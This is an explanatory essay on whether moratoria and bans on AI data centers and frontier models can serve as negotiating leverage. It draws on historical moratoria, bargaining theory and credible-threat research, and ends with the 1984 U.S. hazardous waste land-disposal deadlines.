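# Moratoria on AI Development as Negotiating Leverage, and Technology Bans That Backfired

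## What a moratorium is and the purposes it can serve

A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, lasting until a set date or until some stated condition holds. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed moratoria on several parts of the AI industry, from training new models to building data centers, which house the computers that run them. Governments have acted most often on data centers. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that at least 100 American localities had approved a pause by July 2026.

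Some supporters of such a halt want it as a means to another end. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, says a data center moratorium "isn't the end goal" but "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, takes the opposing view in *Pausing isn't policy*, a reply in Asterisk to the national moratorium bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. She writes that a pause is no substitute for governing the technology and asks what lawmakers plan to do with the time it would provide.

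These positions address somewhat different questions. Purser judges a moratorium by what it would do once in force. The leverage argument requires only that AI companies dislike the prospect of a moratorium enough to accept rules they would otherwise fight, and even a badly designed one might have that effect.

### Definitions and design choices

In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (2016), the legal scholars Herzog and Parson trace the word "moratorium" to Roman law, where an imperial edict could give a debtor extra time to pay. They place the modern moratorium between permitting an activity and banning it. When the moratorium ends, the activity may resume as before, resume under new controls, or stop for good.

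Strictly, a ban has no planned end, but people also use the word for any legal halt, temporary or not. An enacted ban has legal force. A threatened ban is a bill, a ballot measure or a campaign promise, and it may change behavior if the people it targets expect it to pass. Maine's legislature approved a data center moratorium in 2026, but the governor vetoed it, so it remained a threatened ban. New York used an executive order to impose a one-year pause on environmental permits for large data centers, and that pause took effect.

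Whether a ban is enacted or only threatened matters for leverage, which is the power to win a concession by making the other side's position worse if talks fail. A concession is something the other side would not have granted without the ban or the threat of one. An enacted ban costs a builder money for every month of delay, while a threatened ban costs nothing until someone believes the threat.

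Anyone drafting a moratorium has to decide its scope (which activities stop), who imposes it, whom it binds, and its termination condition (the date, finding or law that ends it).

It is hard to define what a moratorium should cover. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to outlaw "artificial superintelligence". Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. OpenAI released a model called Astra the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quoted the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that equals human reasoning.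 If Brockman was right, a ban aimed at a future technology might already cover a product that people were using.

A group can impose a moratorium on itself, or an outside authority can impose one on it. Herzog and Parson point out that a group that binds itself usually has only persuasion to keep its members in line. An outside authority may have law and money. A well-known open letter in 2023 called on AI labs to pause for at least six months and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not (recalled in a release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

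Maine's bill set an end date of November 2027 for its moratorium. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium would end when Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, so the companies under it can't end it themselves and can only lobby Congress. A condition can also be so strict or vague that the moratorium becomes hard to distinguish from a ban. Herzog and Parson found that the ETC Group, a campaign group, used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably for what it wanted done about climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate.

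### Twelve historical moratoria

Herzog and Parson came to the subject through climate engineering. They had collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on it, most with no explanation of what good the moratorium would do or how. No earlier scholarly study had compared more than two cases, so they assembled twelve, seven from international diplomacy and five from contested science and technology, all since roughly the mid-twentieth century.

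The sample includes only moratoria that took effect, formally or in practice. That was a sensible choice for the study's purposes, but it excludes bans that were only ever threatened, and half of the leverage argument is about threats.

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose into three types. People seek a *risk-management moratorium* when they believe that an activity could do serious and poorly understood harm, that existing controls are inadequate, and that continuing it will make matters worse, usually because it is growing fast. The pause gives researchers time to study the danger and regulators time to write controls, so it has to be narrow enough to let that research continue. Both outsiders and insiders, the people who carry out the activity, can support it. Some insiders share the worry, while others may go along because a pause calms the public and heads off harsher outside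 restrictions.

Two of the twelve cases fit this description cleanly, with different results. Biologists themselves backed a pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. During the pause, they sorted experiments by expected risk and adapted familiar laboratory containment methods to each level. Research resumed under cautious guidelines, which were later loosened without mishap. A pause on research that can make viruses more dangerous was less successful. Herzog and Parson judged that it favored the researchers' interests too much, and that the resulting controls looked so permissive that they increased outside alarm. Widely publicized safety failures at laboratories added to that alarm. Federal funding agencies then imposed a broader moratorium, which was still in effect when the study appeared.

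Supporters of a *principled-conflict moratorium* think the activity is wrong whatever its risks. They would prefer a permanent ban but lack the support to get it, so they settle for a moratorium. They may treat it as a ban in all but name or as a victory to rally around, or they may expect opinion to move their way while it lasts. Herzog and Parson conjecture that insiders never support such a moratorium, so a government or another outside authority has to impose it. The political conflict continues during the moratorium, and no finding about risk will settle it. The only pure example among the twelve is a de facto moratorium on fetal research, where the conflict eased partly because scientists developed sources of stem cells other than embryos.

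In a *bargaining moratorium*, the parties already understand their material interests and expect that some deal would suit them all, but each is tempted in the meantime to do things that would wreck the talks. Antarctica is the clearest case. Seven countries had claimed territory there by the 1940s, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognized none. The 1959 treaty left existing claims, and objections to them, unchanged. But it barred new or enlarged claims, and nothing a country did in Antarctica under the treaty could strengthen its case. Building a base to bolster a claim therefore became pointless, and the parties could get on with research.

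The other clear bargaining cases concern nuclear weapons tests, an oil and gas field that crosses the maritime border between the United States and Mexico, and a class of complaints under the World Trade Organization's intellectual property rules. In all four cases, the moratorium's supporters were the negotiating parties themselves, all of them states. The parties have to negotiate during such a moratorium, and it has to last long enough for them to do so.

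The remaining five cases belong to no single type. The moratoria on whaling, human cloning and dumping radioactive waste at sea mixed concern about risk with moral objection. Those on genetically modified crops in the European Union and on mining in Antarctica also had an element of bargaining. Such mixtures are to be expected, because people who object on moral grounds are seldom numerous enough to win alone, so they recruit allies who care about risk.

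Such coalitions have a drawback that becomes clear once the evidence comes in. The whaling regime's Scientific Committee repeatedly reported that whalers could hunt some species without risk of extinction. Opponents whose objections were largely moral responded by criticizing the committee's methods. In the dumping case, the assessments remained ambiguous, and each side used them to defend its existing position. The opponents eventually gathered enough support to turn the moratorium into a full prohibition, regardless of what the assessments had found.

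Herzog and Parson conclude that the processes that run during a moratorium "carry most of the weight" in deciding how the matter ends, while the halt supplies time and a setting. Their best evidence is probably the contrast between recombinant DNA and virus research, since insiders backed a pause in both cases but the quality of the assessment and the rules differed. These are only two cases, though, and the laboratory failures make even that comparison less clear. The study also doesn't measure what would have happened without a moratorium in any of its cases.

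The finding still gives reason to ask Purser's question about the time gained. Brookings similarly argues that a pause on data centers is worthwhile if officials use it to gather data, make the companies' plans more transparent and work out terms with residents. The finding weakens the leverage argument less than it first seems to, because that argument is about what gets the work started. If legislators and companies would never write rules while construction continued, the halt matters even though the rules do most of the good.

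### Mutual restraint and imposed halts

The halt in the Jacobin argument works in nearly the opposite way to Herzog and Parson's bargaining moratorium, although both are used to reach a deal. In a bargaining moratorium, the parties bind themselves, and the halt helps by keeping any of them from gaining an advantage during the talks. It must be reasonably even-handed, or some party will refuse to comply. Under the leverage argument, residents, campaigners or legislators stop someone else's business and offer to let it restart in return for a concession, so the halt is useful because it harms the business. The success of the Antarctic claims moratorium is therefore no evidence that a halt imposed on a technology company would make the company concede anything.

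The trade complaints case is a little closer. Poorer countries wanted the complaints stopped, while a minority of countries rich in intellectual property wanted to keep them. The moratorium stopped the complaints provisionally. The minority could accept this partly because it let them find out what they would lose by the concession before making it permanent. But they agreed to the moratorium without anyone shutting down their industries first.

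The closest thing to leverage in the study appears under risk management, where insiders accept a pause to avoid a worse one. Their fear of an outside ban produces restraint that would not otherwise have occurred. Herzog and Parson offer this as a motive insiders may have, and do not try to measure how often it was decisive.

Some leaders in AI also support mutual restraint. The release from Sanders's office cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favored trying to slow down on similar terms. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Governments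 would agree to the halt with each other and then impose it on their companies by law. Before any halt, Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping. They propose the halt for safety and do not offer to trade it for anything.

Most of the American debate concerns imposed moratoria. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill containing both a ban and a moratorium. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) covers Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the measures in the table is law.

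| What would stop | Current example | When the halt would end | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of data centers | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, covering large AI data centers | When Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation | Brookings |
| Training of frontier models | Sanders and Casar bill, its pause on advanced AI development | When a new federal department has issued safety rules | Roll Call |
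| Release of models | MONITOR Act | Model by model, on approval | Hashim and colleagues |
| Work towards superintelligence | Sanders and Casar bill, its ban on superintelligence | Never | Axios |

Only the halts on data centers and on training are strictly moratoria. The MONITOR Act is closer to a license, and the prohibition on superintelligence is a plain ban. The ban's sponsors could still use it as an opening position and settle for less, but its terms offer developers nothing in return for a concession.

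## How a ban could force concessions

Activists who favor data center moratoria often describe them as a substitute for money and political access. Taylor and Levin (2026), in *The fight against AI datacenters isn’t just about tech*, call disruptive protest "a form of leverage for people who lack wealth and political connections" and say the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is meant to force regulation. Astra Taylor made the same case in the Democracy Now! interview *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance & Fighting “Billionaire Big Tech Agenda”*. She was answering Holly Buck, an environmental scholar who also wants democratic control of AI but expects a moratorium to push AI's burdens onto places with weaker rules.

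Taylor and Buck want similar concessions from the companies but disagree about whether stopping construction would make the companies grant them. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, can at least show what would have to be true for Taylor to be right.

### The no-deal outcome

A company that can build without anyone's consent has little reason to negotiate. Its position depends on what it is left with if talks fail, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point.

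The mathematician John Nash made this the starting point of his theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much two parties, such as an employer and a labor union, should each expect to get when they could both gain by cooperating in more than one way. He assumed that both were rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knew the other's preferences. He measured each side's satisfaction as a number, with zero for no cooperation, so any number above zero was a gain from agreeing.

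Nash then proposed some conditions for a reasonable settlement. The parties should not accept a deal if another available deal would make both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would choose a certain deal from a wide range, they should still choose it when some of the other deals are unavailable. He proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that makes the product of the two parties' gains as large as possible. When the parties can pay each other and money is a good measure of what they want, both make the same profit from the agreement.

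Each side gets the value of its no-deal outcome plus half of what the agreement adds. A side with a good no-deal outcome therefore gets more, and anything that worsens that outcome makes it willing to accept a worse deal.

Nash's 1950 paper doesn't quite cover bans, however. He limited it to cases in which neither party could affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, and a ban needs no such consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to threats. In the extended version, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, each party first commits itself to what it will do if talks fail. Those commitments fix the no-deal outcome, and the parties bargain from there. The threats have to be binding, because a threat that a party could drop after a refusal would not change the no-deal outcome.

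That is a lot to assume in politics. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. A legislature and an industry deal with each other repeatedly, but a legislature can't easily sign away its right to change its mind.

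### Dividing a value of 100

Suppose that building data centers creates a value of 100, which industry and the public can divide through taxes, electricity prices, safety rules or anything else that costs one side and benefits the other. Let dI be what industry gets without a deal, and dP what the public gets. With equal bargaining power, Nash's rule gives the public

y = dP + (100 − dI − dP) / 2

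and leaves the rest to industry. The public receives its no-deal payoff plus half of whatever an agreement adds.

| Situation | dI | dP | Public gets | Industry gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A certain ban | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A 20 percent chance of a ban | 80 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| A certain ban, but industry can earn 60 elsewhere | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| The same, and the ban also costs the public 20 | 60 | −20 | 10 | 90 |

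With no ban, industry can collect the whole 100 by itself, so there is nothing to negotiate. If a ban is certain, industry loses that option and the public's share rises to 50. In the model, the two sides agree before the ban takes effect, so nobody has to stop building.

Most bills are closer to the case with a 20 percent chance of passing. If industry refuses to deal, it expects 80 on average (an 80 percent chance of 100 and a 20 percent chance of nothing), so it concedes 10 to remove the risk. A bill that is unlikely to pass can therefore still win something, roughly in proportion to its odds. The figure of 10 also assumes that industry cares only about averages. Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) explains that the party more averse to risk gets a smaller share because it is more eager to avoid a breakdown. A developer that had borrowed heavily to finance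 one project might concede more than 10.

In the last row, the ban also hurts the public, perhaps through lost tax revenue and construction jobs. If industry keeps everything when there is no ban, the public's gain simplifies to half the difference between the ban's cost to industry and its cost to the public. Here that is half of 20 (40 minus 20), or 10. If the cost to the public rose to 40, the public would gain nothing, and above 40 it would make the concessions.

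So a narrower ban can be a better threat than a total halt. If industry would lose 100 and the public 60 under a total halt, threatening it would win concessions worth 20. Threatening a narrower ban that reduced those losses to 70 and 10 would win 30.

The formula treats the 60 that industry can earn elsewhere as income it receives whenever there is no deal. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticized economists for routinely treating such alternatives this way. In their analysis, an alternative that a party can take only by leaving the talks affects the deal only if leaving would be better than staying. In their experiment, this prediction did well compared with the conventional one.

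Muthoo illustrates the point with a house sale. A seller and buyer would ordinarily settle on £60,000. If someone else offers the seller £59,000, the buyer can ignore it, since he knows she would rather have his £60,000. If the rival offer is above £60,000, he has to match it.

The same reasoning applies to a company that earns nothing under a total ban but could abandon the talks and earn 60 elsewhere. Staying would bring it only 50, so the public has to give it 60 to keep it in the talks and gets 40, twice the figure in the table. If the company could earn only 45 elsewhere, its threat to leave would not be credible and the public would get the full 50. The table's figure of 20 is right for a company that can earn the 60 while it negotiates, which Muthoo calls an inside option. A large cloud company that builds in other states while it contests a ban in one of them is in roughly that position,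 unlike a developer with one site and one customer.

### Who writes the proposal, and who can wait

Equal division assumes that both sides shape the agreement. But in legislation, one side often controls the text, and everyone else can only accept or reject it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this arrangement in local spending referendums. An official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure. If voters reject it, they get a fallback set by law, such as zero spending or last year's budget.

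In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will approve for a new one, even though under standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a budget that every one of them considers too large. Romer and Rosenthal suggested a similar danger in legislatures. A rule that cuts an agency's budget to zero unless lawmakers renew it is meant to control spending, but it could increase spending on an agency that nobody would let close.

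They also proposed testing the theory on school districts in Oregon, which could raise a certain amount without asking voters. This fallback amount depended on a figure from 1916, differed widely between districts, and was zero in many. If the theory is right, districts with the lowest fallback should spend the most, other things being equal. Their 1978 article contained this prediction but no results, so it is more useful as an explanation of how fallbacks might work than as evidence of how much they matter.

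A moratorium campaign tries to change the fallback, which Romer and Rosenthal treated as fixed. If legislators then controlled the text of the law that would end the halt, they could get more than an equal split. If the ban were certain, they could demand almost all of the 100, because industry would get nothing by refusing.

The same power could help industry. Suppose company lobbyists effectively write the law that would end the ban, and the ban is costing the public 20. The public might then accept very weak rules, or even a subsidy of almost 20, to restart construction. Both opponents and supporters of a moratorium could reasonably worry about this.

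Patience also matters. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled its role in bargaining in 1982, and he and his coauthors explain the model in their 1989 survey. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, with no limit on the number of rounds. Either can refuse an offer and make a counteroffer, but each refusal takes time, and both would rather have their money sooner.

Each proposer has to offer only enough that the other would rather accept now than wait to make a counteroffer. Under Rubinstein's assumptions, this produces a single outcome, and the parties reach it immediately. Whoever proposes first has an advantage, but it disappears as the time between offers shrinks. The shares then depend on how fast the prize loses value for each side. If it loses 2 percent of its value each month for industry and 1 percent for the public, the public gets two thirds. In a version where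 each side loses a fixed amount each round, the side that loses less gets everything, or nearly everything.

A halt gives the public leverage through delay only if industry is in more of a hurry than the public. Muthoo compares this to a strike, in which a union with a large strike fund or a firm with a full warehouse can hold out longer. Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before confronting the miners' union. An AI company with plenty of computing capacity, or with projects that a moratorium exempts, has something like a stockpile. A town that has already budgeted for a data center's taxes is more like a union with no strike fund.

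### What the model leaves out

The example has only two parties, but disputes over AI involve rival companies, utilities, labor unions, residents and several levels of government. Adding even one party can make the result unpredictable. In an example by the economist Avner Shaked, included in the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, three people take turns proposing how to divide a sum. If they are reasonably patient, any division can be a stable outcome.

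Parties on the same side may also have different interests. A company that already has large data centers might benefit from a halt that stops its competitors from catching up. And an agreement with one government may not bind the others. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends that any federal rules in a moratorium law leave states and localities free to adopt stricter ones. That protects residents, but a company could then accept the federal terms and still face a county ban.

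Nash also assumes that bargainers know each other's preferences, whereas legislators rarely know what a proposed rule would cost a company, and the company has a reason to exaggerate. Muthoo notes that talks can fail under these conditions even when a deal would benefit everyone. The parties may also change their behavior during the dispute. For example, a government could tighten a ban one month and stop enforcing it the next. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds such choices to Rubinstein's model and finds that it can then have more than one outcome.

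Fixing the total at 100 also means that industry loses exactly as much as the public gains from each concession. With some concessions, industry loses much less than that. A requirement to report safety tests might cost a company little and benefit everyone else a great deal. If so, even a weak threat could be enough to win it.

Money can't compensate for some harms, however. A resident might accept a lower electricity bill in exchange for noise, but a share of AI revenue would not compensate someone who thinks the technology could kill everyone. That person values the halt itself. Suppose the ban's supporters value it at 50 and industry can earn 60 elsewhere. The two no-deal payoffs add up to 110, more than the 100 available, so no agreement can satisfy both sides. Herzog and Parson's principled-conflict moratoria are of this kind, so calling them leverage misdescribes what their supporters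 want.

### The five premises of the leverage argument

For a ban to produce the concession its supporters want, five things have to be true:

1. The other side believes the ban will come.
2. It believes the ban will end if it complies.
3. The activity cannot move elsewhere.
4. Those who impose the ban can bear its cost.
5. The party that the ban hurts can grant what they demand.

Doubts about whether a bill will pass, some relocation, or moderate harm to the public would each shrink the concession without eliminating it. But the companies a ban hurts would have no deal to accept if the ban would remain after they complied, or if they couldn't comply.

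**Belief that the ban will come.** If industry thinks a bill has no chance, its no-deal outcome stays at 100 and it concedes nothing. The threat has to be credible, meaning that industry expects legislators to carry it out if companies refuse to concede. Making the threat more severe doesn't necessarily help. Muthoo imagines a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a million stolen dollars. They settle on a bribe of half a million however long the prison sentence would be, because the policeman gets nothing by reporting the thief and both of them know it. Legislators who would suffer from their own ban have a similar problem, and the economist Thomas Schelling studied how negotiators can overcome it by limiting their own options.

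Local threats already have some credibility. Taylor and Levin report that in 2025 local opposition blocked or stalled about 48 data center projects worth an estimated $156 billion. That should worry a developer applying to a county board, but it is weaker evidence about the odds of a national ban, which would need the support of Congress.

**Companies must believe that concessions will end the ban.** A company that expects the ban to continue whatever it does gains nothing by conceding, and would do better to spend the money on lawsuits, lobbying for repeal or building elsewhere. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is vulnerable to this problem because it sets so many conditions. Nat Purser's Asterisk essay lists six: government review of AI products before release, policies to prevent job displacement, protection from higher electricity rates, a community veto over data centers, an end to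 subsidies for them, and union labor requirements. A company could support four of these and still be unable to build because the other two were not met.

Making the threat of a ban more believable can also make the promise to lift it less believable. People who want a ban for its own sake can threaten one credibly because they would be happy to carry it out, but that gives a company little reason to trust them to lift it. Legislators who obviously want construction to resume can credibly promise to lift a ban, but their threat to impose or maintain one is less believable.

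**A ban gives the public more leverage when industry cannot easily move.** Leakage, the share of a banned activity that reappears in places the ban does not reach, improves industry's outcome if no deal is reached. If everything could move at no cost, the public would win no concessions and would lose the data centers. Purser expects a national moratorium to send construction to friendlier countries, and she points out that the United States would lose the leverage of having the facilities on its own territory. The bill tries to prevent this by restricting exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable rules. A county cannot restrict exports, so its leverage depends much more on whether its site offers something hard to get elsewhere, such as a power connection that would take years to obtain at another site.

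A government that can't afford a long halt can't credibly threaten one, and companies that recognize this will wait for the halt to end instead of making concessions. Who pays may matter more than the total cost to the public. If a halt stops a project that would have paid for a town's new school, the loss might barely affect the state as a whole, but the town's representatives would probably be the first to ask for an exemption.

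Purser also worries that a moratorium led by progressives would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties, although she says it might instead push Republicans to think harder about AI policy. Taylor and Levin see the campaign as an asset because it brings together people who otherwise disagree about politics. Both views could be right, because a cause that unites neighbors at a zoning meeting can still divide Congress along party lines.

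A ban may hurt people who can't give its supporters what they want. A landowner or a construction firm loses money when a data center stalls, but neither can change how an AI company tests its models. Even AI companies have limited power over several of the federal bill's conditions, which only Congress can meet. Job displacement, for example, depends largely on other employers' decisions.

This premise is most plausible when the demand concerns the data center itself. A developer can pay for grid upgrades, install quieter cooling equipment or use less water, and a town can verify that it has done so. Demands less connected to the site require more people to cooperate. The premise is therefore much less plausible for Jacobin's hope of using data centers to win democratic control over AI as a whole than for a local campaign for lower electricity bills.

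### Threatened and enacted bans compared

What each side gets without a deal depends on whether a ban is already in force. The 1989 survey explains that when a union and a firm bargain during a strike, the relevant payoffs are what each side receives while the strike continues. Likewise, under an enacted ban, the stalled sites earn nothing, the public goes without whatever they would have provided, and the side that can endure this more easily has the advantage.

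As long as a ban is only a threat, industry can keep building during the talks, so it benefits from delay, especially if it expects a later ban to exempt projects already under way. Its only reason to settle quickly is the chance that negotiations will fail and the ban will pass. That chance is harder to ignore when a vote is scheduled than when the bill is still in committee.

Enacting the ban reduces doubt about its supporters' resolve. Muthoo describes strikes and wars as costly ways of communicating things that the other side would not believe if merely told. Before a vote, companies may suspect that legislators will back down when construction unions and local treasurers complain. Once the ban passes, companies know that the legislators were willing to face those complaints at least once.

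A moratorium can also give legislators information about how much a rule would cost a company. In Muthoo's account of a strike, a firm with high revenue has more to lose and so tends to settle, while a firm that endures the strike shows that it couldn't afford the raise. A company that accepts a long halt rather than a new rule might likewise be showing that the rule is expensive. But it might instead expect the halt to collapse, or have enough capacity elsewhere, so legislators should be cautious about drawing that conclusion. Muthoo suggests that giving unions access to a firm's accounts could prevent some strikes. Requiring developers to disclose their costs and electricity contracts might prevent some moratoria.

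Proving resolve by enacting a ban leaves the parties less to divide, because value lost during a halt can't be recovered. If a ban destroys 10 of the original 100 units of value before the parties agree, they have 90 left, and an equal split gives them 45 each instead of 50. Someone who wants only the concession therefore does best if everyone expects a ban and the concession comes before it is enacted.

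How an enacted ban ends also affects how much pressure it creates. If a halt ends on a fixed date, industry can wait it out. If a one-year pause lowers industry's no-deal outcome by 10, to 90, the public wins only 5. New York's one-year pause on permits, which Brookings discusses, may therefore produce little leverage unless developers fear that the state will extend it. A halt that lasts until Congress acts creates more pressure, but only if companies believe that Congress will act.

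Enacting a ban also creates groups that want it to continue. Neighbors of a cancelled site may prefer the empty field, competitors with existing data centers may benefit from the shortage, and politicians may have won elections by promising to keep the ban. Meeting the original demand gives these groups no reason to support repeal, since they may never have cared about it.

Enacting a ban with no end date also gives its supporters a procedural advantage. They no longer need a majority to stop construction, because the ban stays in place until its opponents assemble a majority to lift it. A legislature that passed a moratorium as a bargaining tool could later lack the votes to lift it in exchange for concessions.

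Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute. The town may simply have used the year to study the matter and decided that it didn't want large data centers. But a developer elsewhere could still reasonably conclude that cooperating during a pause doesn't guarantee a permit afterward.

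Politicians can make a ban harder to trade for concessions even before it passes. Muthoo explains that negotiators gain power by making public commitments that would be damaging to abandon, as when a government stirs up public opinion before trade talks so that voters will permit few concessions. A candidate who promises voters that no data center will ever open in their county may frighten developers into offering better terms, but will also find it hard to accept them. If the developers have meanwhile promised their investors that they will build there, backing down may be too damaging for either side, even though both would prefer a deal.

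## Whether the other side believes the threat

Companies have some reason to doubt that legislators would go through with a halt that would eliminate jobs and reduce tax revenue in their own districts. Thomas Schelling explained in the 1950s how negotiators can make such threats believable.

### Making a costly threat believable

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that some threats only describe what a person would do anyway. A shopkeeper who threatens to match a rival's price cuts would probably match them without the threat. Other threats would hurt both sides if carried out, such as a union's threat to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Once the employer has refused the raise, a strike may only add to the union's losses, and an employer who understands this will ignore the threat. To make the threat believable, the union must first make it hard for itself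 to back down.

One of Schelling's examples is the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows this. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with someone else that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

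However, the seller could offer the person who took the bet a modest sum to cancel it. The buyer's commitment therefore holds only if that person refuses to release him. A legislature that passes a moratorium has a weaker commitment than the buyer, because it can release itself by repealing the law.

The essay became a chapter of Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing evidence for it while working on foreign aid and military negotiations.

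He described the effect of a commitment with a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance". If one driver is visibly going too fast to stop, the other has the last chance to prevent a crash and has to yield. Congress can put a president in the same position by attaching a provision to a bill at the end of a session, when the president can only sign or lose the whole bill.

Under an ordinary moratorium bill, by contrast, construction continues unless the bill's supporters win a majority and the governor's signature. In Maine they won the majority, but the governor vetoed the bill.

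Schelling thought that no threat was too large if the other side believed it, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works. But a threat can be so large that it is hard to believe. A company might dismiss talk of a national halt and still worry about a county's six-month pause. Schelling considered the best defense to be acting before anyone makes the threat, as a developer does by pouring the foundations before legislators start discussing a ban.

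In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways leaders can show that they mean their threats. They can tie their hands by making sure they will suffer if they back down, for example by angering their own voters. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Leaders lose nothing by making a public promise if the other side gives way, but they can't recover money already spent on mobilization.

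A governor who tells voters that she will sign a moratorium unless companies accept safety rules is tying her hands. A county that stops issuing permits for three months, and loses the fees, is sinking a cost. The governor gives up less than the county if the companies concede, but if they refuse, she has to choose between a ban she may not want and voters who feel cheated.

Some actions combine Fearon's two methods. Slantchev (2005) argued in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilization costs money whatever happens and also improves a country's chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive afterward. In a model with both effects, bluffing is possible again. A short moratorium probably has both effects too, because it costs revenue now and attracts supporters who will resent its end. A company therefore can't be sure that a town willing to pay for a three-month pause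 would pay for a three-year one. Still, Quek tested Fearon's two methods and two others experimentally in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, and found that each could improve credibility when the costs were high.

### The hazardous waste deadlines of 1984

Legislators can also commit themselves to a threat by passing a law with an automatic penalty. The U.S. Congress did this in the *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, which set dates for banning the disposal of untreated hazardous waste on or under the ground. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could keep land disposal legal by issuing standards for treating each waste beforehand. People in the field called the automatic penalties "hammers".

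EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988) gives the dates in the law and the agency's record up to that point. Needleman's *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994) covers the later rules.

| Deadline | Wastes | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 8, 1986 | Solvents and dioxins | Issued standards one day early |
| July 8, 1987 | The "California list", including wastes with cyanides, toxic metals or PCBs | Issued standards that day for some; the ban took effect without them for others |
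| August 8, 1988 | First third of the other listed wastes | Issued standards for only some |
| June 8, 1989 | Second third | Issued a rule that month, but many wastes still had no standard |
| May 8, 1990 | Everything left | Issued the last rule that day |

EPA fell furthest behind on the two deadlines with a mild penalty, known as the "soft hammer". If it missed one of these deadlines to set a standard for a waste, companies could keep putting that waste in landfills and ponds with double liners and groundwater monitoring, provided they certified that they had no practical alternative. The "hard hammer" of May 1990 would have banned nearly all land disposal of any waste that still lacked a standard.

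Two months before that date, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Waste Disposal Deadlines Approaching* (1990) reported that John Biedry, a manager at the treatment company Chemical Waste Management, said EPA had missed the 1988 and 1989 deadlines, which had made the whole program look less severe than people had expected. Standards covered only 121 wastes by then. Biedry's company was testing a large incinerator in Texas and stood to gain from strict rules, but EPA's 1988 notice confirms that the agency had left gaps.

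EPA then finished on the day the hard hammer was due to take effect. It announced standards for another 349 listed wastes and many unlisted ones, at an estimated cost to industry of $350 million to $440 million a year (EPA 1990). Companies had until August to comply, or until May 1992 if the country lacked the capacity to treat their waste.

The harder penalty may have produced the better result, but EPA had also had more time by 1990. The remaining wastes may also have been easier, since the schedule had put the most hazardous and common ones first.

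The deadline also affected the quality of the rules. Some wastes counted as hazardous because they were flammable, corrosive or likely to react violently. EPA had warned in its proposal that diluting such wastes could leave toxic substances in them, but its final rule allowed dilution for most of them. Needleman attributes this to a lack of time and pressure from the hammers. In 1992 a federal appeals court overturned parts of the rule, and EPA had to write new standards for some of the wastes.

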